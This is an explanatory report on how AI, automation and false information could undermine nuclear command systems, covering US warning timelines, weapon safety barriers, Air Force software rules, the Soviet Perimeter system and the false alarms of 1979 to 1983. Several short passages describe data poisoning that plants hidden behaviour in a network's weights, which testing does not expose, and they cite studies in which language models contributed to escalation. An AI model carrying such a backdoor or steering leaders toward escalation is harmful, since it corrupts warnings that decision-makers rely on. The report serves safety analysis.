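# Technical Measures to Reduce AI and Autonomy Risks to Nuclear Command and Crisis Decisions

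## What does a nuclear command system do, and how could AI or false information make it fail?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks, procedures and equipment through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold orders to their nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine need some form of NC3 because nuclear weapons deter others only if someone can order their use, and because a weapon that can go off without an order endangers its owner as well as everyone else.

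Armed forces are adopting AI for work around nuclear command, such as sorting sensor data and defending networks, and it can make mistakes there. Outsiders can also use AI to break into those networks or to fabricate messages and images that leaders may believe. In both cases the harm starts at a particular point between a sensor and a weapon, so it helps to know what those points are.

The American system is the best documented. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, flying command posts, undersea cables and ordinary telephone lines. The armed services added these piece by piece from the 1950s onwards, without an overall design, and the last big upgrade came in the 1980s. AI's role in the system has become a practical question because the Pentagon is now replacing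 much of it, at a cost the Congressional Budget Office estimates at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives a detailed public account of what would happen if a missile left a silo in Russia and headed for the United States. It draws partly on interviews with a former commander of US nuclear forces.

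Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket plume almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the U.S.-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then have about three minutes to judge how confident they are that the attack is real, according to a radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017). The report drew on an interview with Bruce Blair, a leading scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer.

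Five large radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, provide the second check for an attack. They have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. The rule for assessing an attack, called dual phenomenology, requires detection by two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. For example, sunlight that fools an infrared sensor produces no radar echo. The rule does not bind the president, who could order a launch before the radars detect anything.

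Meanwhile, officers are assembling a conference by secure telephone and video. Normally, more senior people join as the evidence gets stronger, but in a massive surprise attack the duty officer in the Pentagon would probably bring in the president immediately. The first call is an emergency conference about what is happening. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, it becomes a "decision conference" with a formal procedure, and the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the choices. Some advisers may be out of reach. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement.

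A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of prepared strike options and communications equipment. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code only proves who is speaking, though people often mistake it for a launch code. The Pentagon's command center then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This could take one minute. Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, four officers must take part in a launch. For land-based missiles, five two-officer crews share responsibility for a squadron of 50, and launching depends on a system of votes among the crews.

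Blair, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2021), estimates that Minuteman missiles would launch from their silos about two minutes after the order, and that submarines would launch theirs after about 15 minutes. No one can recall the missiles after launch.

The time available for all this depends on where the attack starts. In its guide to launch authority, the Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, while one from a submarine nearer the American coast might take half that.

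| Step | Land-based missile, about 30 minutes' flight | Closer submarine launch, about 15 minutes' flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | First minute or two | First minute or two |
| Warning teams assess it | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Radar confirms it | About 10 minutes after launch | Varies with the launch position |
| President is briefed and decides | Less than 10 minutes | 7 or 8 minutes at the very most |
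| Command center sends the order | About 1 minute | About 1 minute |
| Silo-based missiles fire | About 2 minutes | About 2 minutes |

The submarine figure for the president's decision is what remains of the 15 minutes after subtracting the time for the steps that do not get shorter. It includes the time needed to find the president and connect the call. All these numbers are approximate, and several come from one man's estimates.

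In the hardest case, the president must decide quickly whether to launch the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them or the command system. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so a president could wait. Analysts disagree about how much danger the option of a fast launch adds. Critics point to the false alarms of the Cold War. Defenders reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. That reply is convincing for an isolated signal when tensions are low, but much less so during a war scare, when other false information also points to an attack.

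### Other nuclear states

Far less is public about other countries' systems, and countries define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes warning, planning and the direction of forces.

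The broad structure of some other countries' systems is known. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that Russia, like the United States, has a vast Cold War system with a single decision-maker at the top. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, so China can add new technology faster. India and Pakistan give authority to committees under their prime ministers and keep their command centers close to the capital, which leaves fewer sites for an attacker to destroy. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling submarine captains what to do if all communication with home is lost, a practice with no known American counterpart.

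These differences limit how well lessons from the American case apply to other countries. Having only ten minutes to decide is a problem for a country that plans to be able to launch before incoming warheads land, while a country with few command sites may worry more about losing them. The public record on the American system is also incomplete, because the rules for certifying NC3 equipment and the details of modern weapon locks are secret.

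### Positive and negative control

Two requirements apply to every part of the chain. Positive control ensures that the forces carry out an authorised order, and negative control ensures that no weapon is used without one. American officials call this pair "always/never". Many measures that strengthen one kind of control weaken the other.

Aircraft back up the command centers on the ground. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how a crew in the air can launch Minuteman missiles if the launch centers below are out of action, and how an officer on board can direct nuclear operations under secret rules for passing down authority. An enemy therefore cannot prevent retaliation by destroying a few buildings. But the aircraft also mean that launch orders can come from more places and that the system must trust more people.

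Safeguards against misuse create the opposite risk, that a genuine order will be blocked. Most American nuclear weapons contain a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only when it receives the right code. Two people must act together at critical steps, and no single person knows enough to complete them alone. A missing code or the death of the second officer would therefore stop a genuine order. Hays points out that the locks' designers wanted them to slow the process and leave time for a last human check. Software tuned for speed works against that purpose.

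Some measures avoid this trade-off. A better authentication method can make forgery harder without delaying genuine messages, and a radio link that resists jamming can carry an order to stop as well as an order to fire. Such measures are worth looking for first because they improve one kind of safety without reducing the other.

### What the AI terms mean

Machine learning is software that derives its rules from examples, whereas older software follows rules that programmers wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that missile-warning systems have long used rule-based software, and that nuclear planners have preferred programs whose reasoning they can trace. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, so it can summarise reports or draft options. Autonomy is a machine's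 capacity to carry out a task without further human input.

Machine-learning models have some characteristic weaknesses. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model trained only on peacetime launches may misclassify a wartime one. The problem is especially bad in nuclear command because there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attacks to learn from. An adversarial input is data that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misinterpret it, such as a decoy's heat signature that a classifier mistakes for a missile's. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the training data so that the model learns errors or hidden behaviour before it goes into service.

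### Six ways to go wrong

Most of the harm that AI or false information could do to nuclear command comes by one of six routes.

- A warning can be wrong. Software may report a missile that does not exist, as the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system did in 1983, or miss one that does. Su and colleagues add that the fear of missing a real attack can itself push states to automate faster.
- An intruder can corrupt a network, and so delay an order or alter sensor data. Cortino and Murphy raise a further danger, that the victim takes the intrusion for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and blames the wrong country. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so even an intruder with limited aims could cause this kind of alarm.
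- Someone can fabricate a message. A forged launch order has to get past the authentication codes. A forged video of a foreign leader announcing an attack does not, because it can reach officials through the news or their own phones.
- Software can give bad advice. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation.
- An autonomous vehicle can do something that its owner did not intend. An uncrewed boat that follows a missile submarine has no say over nuclear weapons, yet the submarine's owner may conclude that somebody is preparing to destroy its means of retaliation.
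- A weapon can launch without proper authority. A software fault, an intruder or an insider might defeat the controls, or a government might choose to automate part of the launch, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system.

They can also arrive together. In a scenario that Hays wrote to test the American system, months of intrusions and attempts to poison training data come before a crisis in Europe. Russian forces then go on alert, and satellites pick up ambiguous heat signatures. No single item would justify a launch, but officials might treat several products of one deception as independent confirmation of each other. This is an example of what engineers call common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once. A single program that interprets both satellite and radar data would create the same problem inside the warning system, even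 if the sensors themselves were different.

### AI in nuclear command in late 2026

Nuclear command systems have used AI for decades, if rule-based software counts as AI. NORAD also has a newer tool, Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for its operators. Mishra and Reiner treat it as an example of machine learning in support of early warning.

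Experts have read the same evidence on newer systems differently. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI had already begun. They noted that Strategic Command had said it wanted AI to speed up human decisions, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with American nuclear weapons laboratories. Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. His reading fits the public facts better, because research at a weapons laboratory, or a test of what a model knows about nuclear matters, does not give AI a role in the chain of command. But he also considered it almost certain that AI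 would enter NC3 indirectly, through the intelligence and conventional systems that surround it.

The picture for 2026 is similar. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear progress they named was in NC3 cybersecurity. AI may be used next in warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Human operators still interpret the warnings. There is almost no public evidence about whether other countries are using AI in their nuclear systems, so we can't conclude that they are holding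 back.

Cortino and Murphy report that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under "human control". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement is not legally binding and includes no way to check what either side builds. A month later, the US Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the requirement for positive human action to carry them out.

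### Why a human decision is not enough

The Biden–Xi formula is worthwhile, requires little of either government, and deals well with one failure. If both governments keep to it, neither will build a machine that decides on its own to start a nuclear war.

Requiring human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons does very little to prevent the other failures. A president who orders retaliation because of a false warning, a forged video or a language model's poor recommendation still has full control over the decision. If an intruder blocks a genuine order, a human has still made the decision, but the order does not arrive. The rule does not cover the uncrewed boat, because its actions do not involve a decision to use nuclear weapons. Even an unauthorised launch may involve a human decision, by someone without the authority to make it.

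In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, which Shanahan quotes, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends this promise to the sensors and analysts that supply the information, but it is unclear what it requires of them. Su and colleagues find that states have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. A person who watches a screen and approves what it shows might satisfy some definitions.

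To catch an error, that person needs time, another source of information, and a reason to doubt the machine, but people under pressure tend to trust it. According to Hays, good AI could make warning data clearer sooner, giving more people more time to confer. This would help if commanders used the extra time to check for errors rather than deciding faster.

The person must also know there is something to check. Shanahan worries most that leaders may not realise AI has shaped the information they are given. An analyst might use a language model for a report unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a colleague might later draw on that report in a nuclear assessment, with no label showing that a judgement came from AI. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, but it would only catch the uses that officials know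 about.

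## How do engineers keep software from launching a nuclear weapon on its own?

An American nuclear weapon needs several different inputs before it can detonate, and its designers try to ensure that no single source can supply them all. People provide some, the command system provides a code, and the physical conditions of a real flight provide others. To detonate the weapon, a faulty program or an intruder controlling a program would have to produce every input.

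The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order on warhead safety, limits the chance that a weapon detonates prematurely to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash. The Department of the Air Force's hardware design manual, DAFMAN 91-118 (2023), requires the chance that faults cause an unintended programmed launch to stay below one in a trillion over a missile's lifetime.

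Nobody can confirm such numbers by testing, so engineers have to calculate them. If a launch requires two barriers to fail, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of both failing is one in a trillion. But if the barriers share a chip, and a one-in-100-million fault in that chip defeats both, the risk is about one in 100 million, or ten thousand times higher. Many of the rules below exist to keep barriers independent. The Air Force's numbers cover only faults and failures. No similar calculation works for sabotage, because attackers don't act at random.

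### Barriers in the weapon and the launch path

The coded lock, or permissive action link, is the barrier that depends most directly on the command system. Air Force rules require a lock of this general kind on its nuclear weapon systems, and Minuteman missiles have an "enable device" with the same function. It must stay shut until authorisation arrives through command channels, allow crews to relock it at any time before launch, and show a lasting sign if anyone attacks or bypasses it. The lock stops a program, thief or rogue crew without the code, but not an order sent with the right code for the wrong reason. It may also be open for part of a mission, so the Air Force tells its safety evaluators to assume that the lock on an aircraft's weapon is open and to show that the other barriers are enough.

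Many nuclear weapons contain a switch, called a strong link, that keeps electrical energy away from the parts that fire the weapon. The switch responds only to a unique signal, a pattern of two kinds of electrical event that represents a person's intent to use the weapon. Engineers choose the pattern so that a short circuit or stray current is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. Because a nearby computer that kept the pattern in memory could send it by mistake, Air Force rules forbid storing it in the signal generator before it is needed. They also require the system to erase it after transmission. A crashed program or corrupted memory should then be unable to operate the switch. An insider who knew the pattern might be able to operate it, but would still need to open the coded lock, which the rules keep separate.

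Other devices check that the weapon has left its aircraft or silo. They may respond to conditions that occur only in flight, such as the forces of a rocket launch. If software sends arming signals to a weapon in storage, these devices keep the weapon from arming. They do not protect against an unauthorised launch, because it produces the same flight conditions as an authorised one.

Some safety features work without any signal. Modern warhead designs rely on three principles, which the U.S. Department of Energy lists as isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means a barrier around the firing parts, and incompatibility means that ordinary electricity can't operate the switch through that barrier. Inoperability means that parts essential for a nuclear explosion stop working in a fire or crash before the barrier fails. The warhead must also be "one-point safe", meaning that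 if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Software can't switch off these physical properties, but they only protect against accidents and wouldn't stop a weapon that someone launches properly on a mistaken order.

The two-person rule protects against a single mistaken or disloyal officer. The Department of the Air Force applies it to equipment as well as procedure, requiring ground-launched missile systems to make it impossible for any one operator to send the authorisation and launch command. The missile also needs separate commands to arm its ignition system and to ignite it, and the ignition command has no effect without the arming command. An intruder who controls one console should therefore be unable to launch a missile. If both consoles run the same software,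 however, one intrusion might let an attacker imitate both officers. The rule also doesn't stop two honest officers who receive the same authentic order from carrying it out, whatever the reason for the order.

### The Air Force's rules for nuclear software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), known as DAFMAN 91-119, contains the most detailed public rules for the code itself. The rules apply to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. The manual's main concept is the "critical signal", an action or message that deliberately brings a weapon closer to use or returns it to safety. Developers must trace each signal from the person who starts it to its final effect, and list every component that could alter it on the way.

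Software may automatically send the final, irreversible launch or release signal, but only after two distinct human actions that an operator can't perform by accident. Cancelling must be easier than proceeding, so a single action is enough to withdraw consent, and commands that make the weapon safe take priority over all other messages. The manual warns against designs that go ahead unless someone objects, such as a system that automatically begins to ready a weapon unless the operator flips a switch.

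Other criteria limit what the program can contain:

- It must not be able to change its own instructions or those of another program.
- It must contain no unused code. The preferred check is statement coverage testing, in which testers run the program and record whether every line executes.
- If it cancels critical signals or makes weapons safe, it must not use random execution or other methods that make the order of its steps unpredictable.
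- Developers should write new software in Ada, C or C++, and it must occupy the same places in memory each time it runs.
- General-purpose computers may not serve in components that can affect a critical signal.

For the most sensitive software, the Air Force also requires a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. A team from outside the developer's company, with separate management and funding, writes its own tests and keeps them secret from the developer. It looks for sabotage as well as mistakes, and must check that the system performs its authorised functions "and nothing else". It should also rebuild the program from source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. The developer can't hire former team members to work on the same program for at least three years. Developers must also protect the tools that translate source code into machine code by buying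 them in ways that hide their purpose from the seller.

These rules are demanding, although a program office that can't meet one may apply for a deviation. Little public evidence shows how well the rules work. No American weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but that record is far too short to confirm a risk as low as one in a billion, and most of it predates today's software.

The Air Force has been rewriting the manual, and in June 2025 more than 80 experts from the service, industry and other parts of government met for three days to work on it. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the aims included keeping up with new technology and giving developers more flexibility, and that the Air Force expected to publish the new version later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 text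 with changes from 2022. That text does not mention machine learning, and there is no public indication of what the new version will require of it.

### Could a neural network meet the rules?

A neural network is a machine-learning model whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The manual has no section on such models, so the answers below are inferences from its general criteria, and an Air Force certifier might disagree with some of them.

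| Criterion | Could a trained network meet it? |
|---|---|
| No self-modification | Yes, if engineers freeze the weights. A model that kept learning in service would depart from the version that the Air Force certified. |
| Predictable execution | Yes, for a frozen network that performs the same calculation every time. A language model that chooses words partly at random would fail unless engineers removed the randomness. |
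| Approved languages and no general-purpose computer | A small network could. A large language model would need very different hardware and supporting software. |
| No unused code | Yes, but passing would prove little. |
| Source code that auditors can easily understand | Only in part. They can read the code that runs the network, but can't read its weights in the same way. |
| Safety requirements traceable to individual functions | Probably not, because training spreads a behaviour across many weights. |
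| Authorised functions "and nothing else" | Not with current methods, for a network complex enough to interpret sensor data. |
| Two human actions before launch | Yes, because the surrounding system can enforce this. |

The rule on unused code shows the problem most clearly. In ordinary software, a hidden function usually sits in code that never runs in normal operation, and coverage testing can expose it. A simple neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input. If someone had poisoned its training data so that one rare pattern produced a dangerous output, the harmful behaviour would be in weights that every test run uses, and the network would still pass.

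Rebuilding the program has a similar weakness. The cross-check team could confirm that the weights on the missile match the ones it examined. But to confirm that those weights came from the stated training data, the team would have to repeat the training exactly, including any poisoned data.

A small neural network with fixed weights could therefore satisfy most of the rules about how software runs, but it would fail those that require reviewers to know everything it might do. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, may bring small networks closer to meeting those rules. For now, the criteria are a good reason to keep trained models away from any component that can create or alter a critical signal.

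### Keeping machine learning outside the launch path

The manual already contains a workable design for this separation. Its editors added it in 2022 so that developers could update some software frequently without certifying the whole weapon system each time. The Department of the Air Force allows this only for software that can't affect critical signals, and only behind strict barriers. The same barriers would suit a machine-learning model.

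The launch software runs on separate processors, or in a part of memory that other programs can't enter. It accepts no data or commands from the frequently updated software. It can send status reports, but only over a physically one-way connection. It sends them automatically because even a request for a report would be an input. When critical signals have to pass through outside equipment, encryption prevents that equipment from reading them.

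Under this arrangement, a model could study a missile's status reports and predict which part will fail next. It could not send the missile anything, so neither an error in the model nor an intruder who had taken it over could reach the launch controls electronically. This is less convenient, because a technician has to go and fix any fault the model finds.

Communications are a harder case. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials see a role for AI in delivering orders quickly and securely, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. Under the manual, equipment has no safety impact on an encrypted signal if it only carries the signal and can't understand or meaningfully alter it. AI software could therefore route a launch order without being able to forge one.

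An AI routing system that met all of these rules could still lose or delay the order. The manual classes this as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem, except when the message is a command to make a weapon safe. The rules are therefore much stronger on negative control than on positive control, and such a system might be a poor choice for a commander who needs orders to get through.

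A model that could only block a launch would raise the same concern. It could not start a war by itself, but an enemy who learned how to fool it could prevent retaliation.

### When the launch path works and the order is wrong

Even with one-way wiring, a model can still influence a launch through the people who act on its output. If the president orders retaliation because of a model's false warning, the codes are genuine and the flight is real, so every barrier works correctly and still lets the weapon reach its target.

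In a smaller example of the same problem, the manual exempts software for planning aircraft missions from nuclear safety certification, because the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. If an AI planning tool suggested the wrong coordinates and a tired officer copied them, the certified software would accept them as a human choice. The rule is a sensible way to prevent a computer from selecting a target by itself, but it does much less to ensure that the person has checked the target.

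Under the Air Force rules, an operator can no longer withdraw consent after launch or release. Test missiles often carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them by radio if they go off course, and some arms control analysts have proposed similar devices for deployed nuclear missiles. A missile's flight time is about 30 minutes, so officials could use such a device to save a city after an unauthorised launch, or after a launch based on a warning they recognised as false too late.

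The main objection to a destruct command is that an enemy could exploit it. Anyone who stole the codes or found a flaw in the receiver might disable a country's retaliatory missiles in flight. Even a suspicion that this was possible could weaken deterrence. Separate codes for each missile would limit the damage from a single theft, and digital signatures could make commands very hard to forge, but neither would help if an insider gave away the whole set of codes. If jamming blocked the command, the missile would continue, as it would today.

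Leaders might also launch sooner if they thought they could change their minds. The country under attack would see missiles approaching without knowing that anyone planned to destroy them, so it might fire back before that happened. The device looks most useful for a single accidental launch, where the owner could warn the other side immediately, and least useful for a large attack ordered in error.

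Air Force rules already require a limited form of disablement, in which a guided missile prevents a nuclear explosion if it can't confirm that it will reach an authorised target. This check doesn't rely on a radio command that an enemy could forge. However, it wouldn't prevent an explosion if the missile were flying accurately to a target that nobody should have chosen.

### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

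All these safeguards depend on a government wanting people to control the launch. The Soviet Union deliberately gave up some of that control with its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Delegating Destruction*. Once active, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. It may still exist in some form.

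Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the official still had to act. It also required evidence of an explosion, so a false satellite warning alone would not have set it off. It may have reduced the pressure for a hasty launch, since leaders who trusted it to retaliate if they died could wait for better information. The danger was that an accidental nuclear explosion might coincide with a communications failure. The official in the bunker would then have had the authority to start a nuclear war and very little information to judge whether the system was right.

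Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand, a system that would retaliate automatically. They later repeated the argument. They worry that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and similar systems leave less time to respond. An attack might destroy the command system before the president could order retaliation, or force a rushed decision. If retaliation were automatic, they argue, an enemy would gain nothing by killing the president first.

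Opponents answer that the machine might fail. Schwartz and Horowitz review these objections and point to the false Soviet warning of 1983 and to the flight-control software that contributed to fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Speed adds to the danger, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse a nuclear strike. Hackers might also attack the system to trigger a war or prevent retaliation.

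Lowther and McGiffin identify a real problem, but the United States has safer ways to address it. Improving its missile submarines and airborne command posts would also make retaliation more certain, while keeping people in the process who can recognise a mistake.

### Could automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. An opponent with nuclear weapons may dismiss a threat as a bluff, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more believable, since fear of retaliation would not stop the computer. The leader gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

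Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, he keeps control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect the NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

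The first two studies surveyed members of the public, who each read one version. The second study dropped an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third surveyed members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
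|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Automation also seemed to have few drawbacks for Russia, since it did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any nuclear threat already strongly affected those views.

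Only the first study found both effects that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August commentary on the research: automated threats were more credible, and they made respondents more willing to back down. The second study found greater credibility but no clear change in willingness to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not clearly find the threats more credible. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates for an automated system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

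The experiment shows that automation can make some people more cautious in an imagined crisis, but not how a real cabinet would respond with intelligence briefings, allies and its own nuclear weapons to consider. In the scenario, the side making the threat also doesn't have to prove that the system is on, which would be a major obstacle in practice. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether software still waits for a human decision, so a leader could gain some of the benefit by bluffing. But an opponent who suspected a bluff might cross the line, and if the system was real, it could launch without a human decision.

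## How can early warning systems use machine learning without raising more false alarms?

Launch controls don't protect against a president acting on a false warning. Between 1979 and 1983, the American and Soviet warning systems both reported missile attacks that were not happening. A software test caused one of these alarms, a faulty chip caused others, and sunlight probably caused the Soviet one. People caught the errors largely by checking other sensors or screens for signs that a real attack would have produced. Machine learning could make such alarms rarer, but it could also remove the second source of information that people used to recognize them as false.

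### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, says that NORAD was testing its computers with simulated attack data, which somehow reached the live warning display, and that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers had instead reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape.

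The false warning went automatically to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, recalled in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received one call reporting 250 missiles and a second reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Jimmy Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

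Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. Brown wrote that officials had conclusively dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The National Security Archive also found that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

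The first fix was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. A similar mix-up followed in March 1980, during tests of a West Coast radar that was not yet in service. A simulated target was mistaken for a real one, and NORAD called a conference to assess it, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a memo to Brown. Later that year NORAD opened a $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs with computers equivalent to its warning computers, so programmers no longer had to test software on the live system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that this kind of false alert should not happen again.

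### 1980: a 46-cent chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Minutes later, a display at the Pentagon also showed an attack.

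Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the communications equipment changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200". The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working correctly.

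Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't build up as they would in a real attack, and they differed between command posts. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers later tested the suspected chip but couldn't reproduce the fault.

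NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- New software traced each message through the system to confirm that what went out matched what had gone in.
- Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. A mismatch reveals that something has corrupted the message.
- Line tests got a format of their own, with no space for a number of missiles.
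- NORAD gained a display of its outgoing warnings, which it had previously had no way to see.
- SAC's duty officer had been under instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors first.

These repairs dealt with the specific faults, but GAO testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). Observers disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater found that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the error, while GAO told Congress that year that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

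According to the National Security Archive's summary, political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the outcome could have been worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time or if relations had been more hostile. He also objects to blaming a cheap chip for a badly designed system. The message format supports his objection. Any chip may eventually fail, but engineers had chosen a format in which a routine line test differed from a nuclear warning by only a few digits.

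### 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the new Soviet Oko satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov treated the warning as false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He also said that Soviet ground radars had shown no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

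*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) used the satellites' orbits to work out the likely cause. Each Oko satellite viewed the American missile fields at a low angle, across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But that night was close to the autumn equinox, and the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. If there were high clouds over the base, they could have reflected sunlight to the satellite from above most of the absorbing air.

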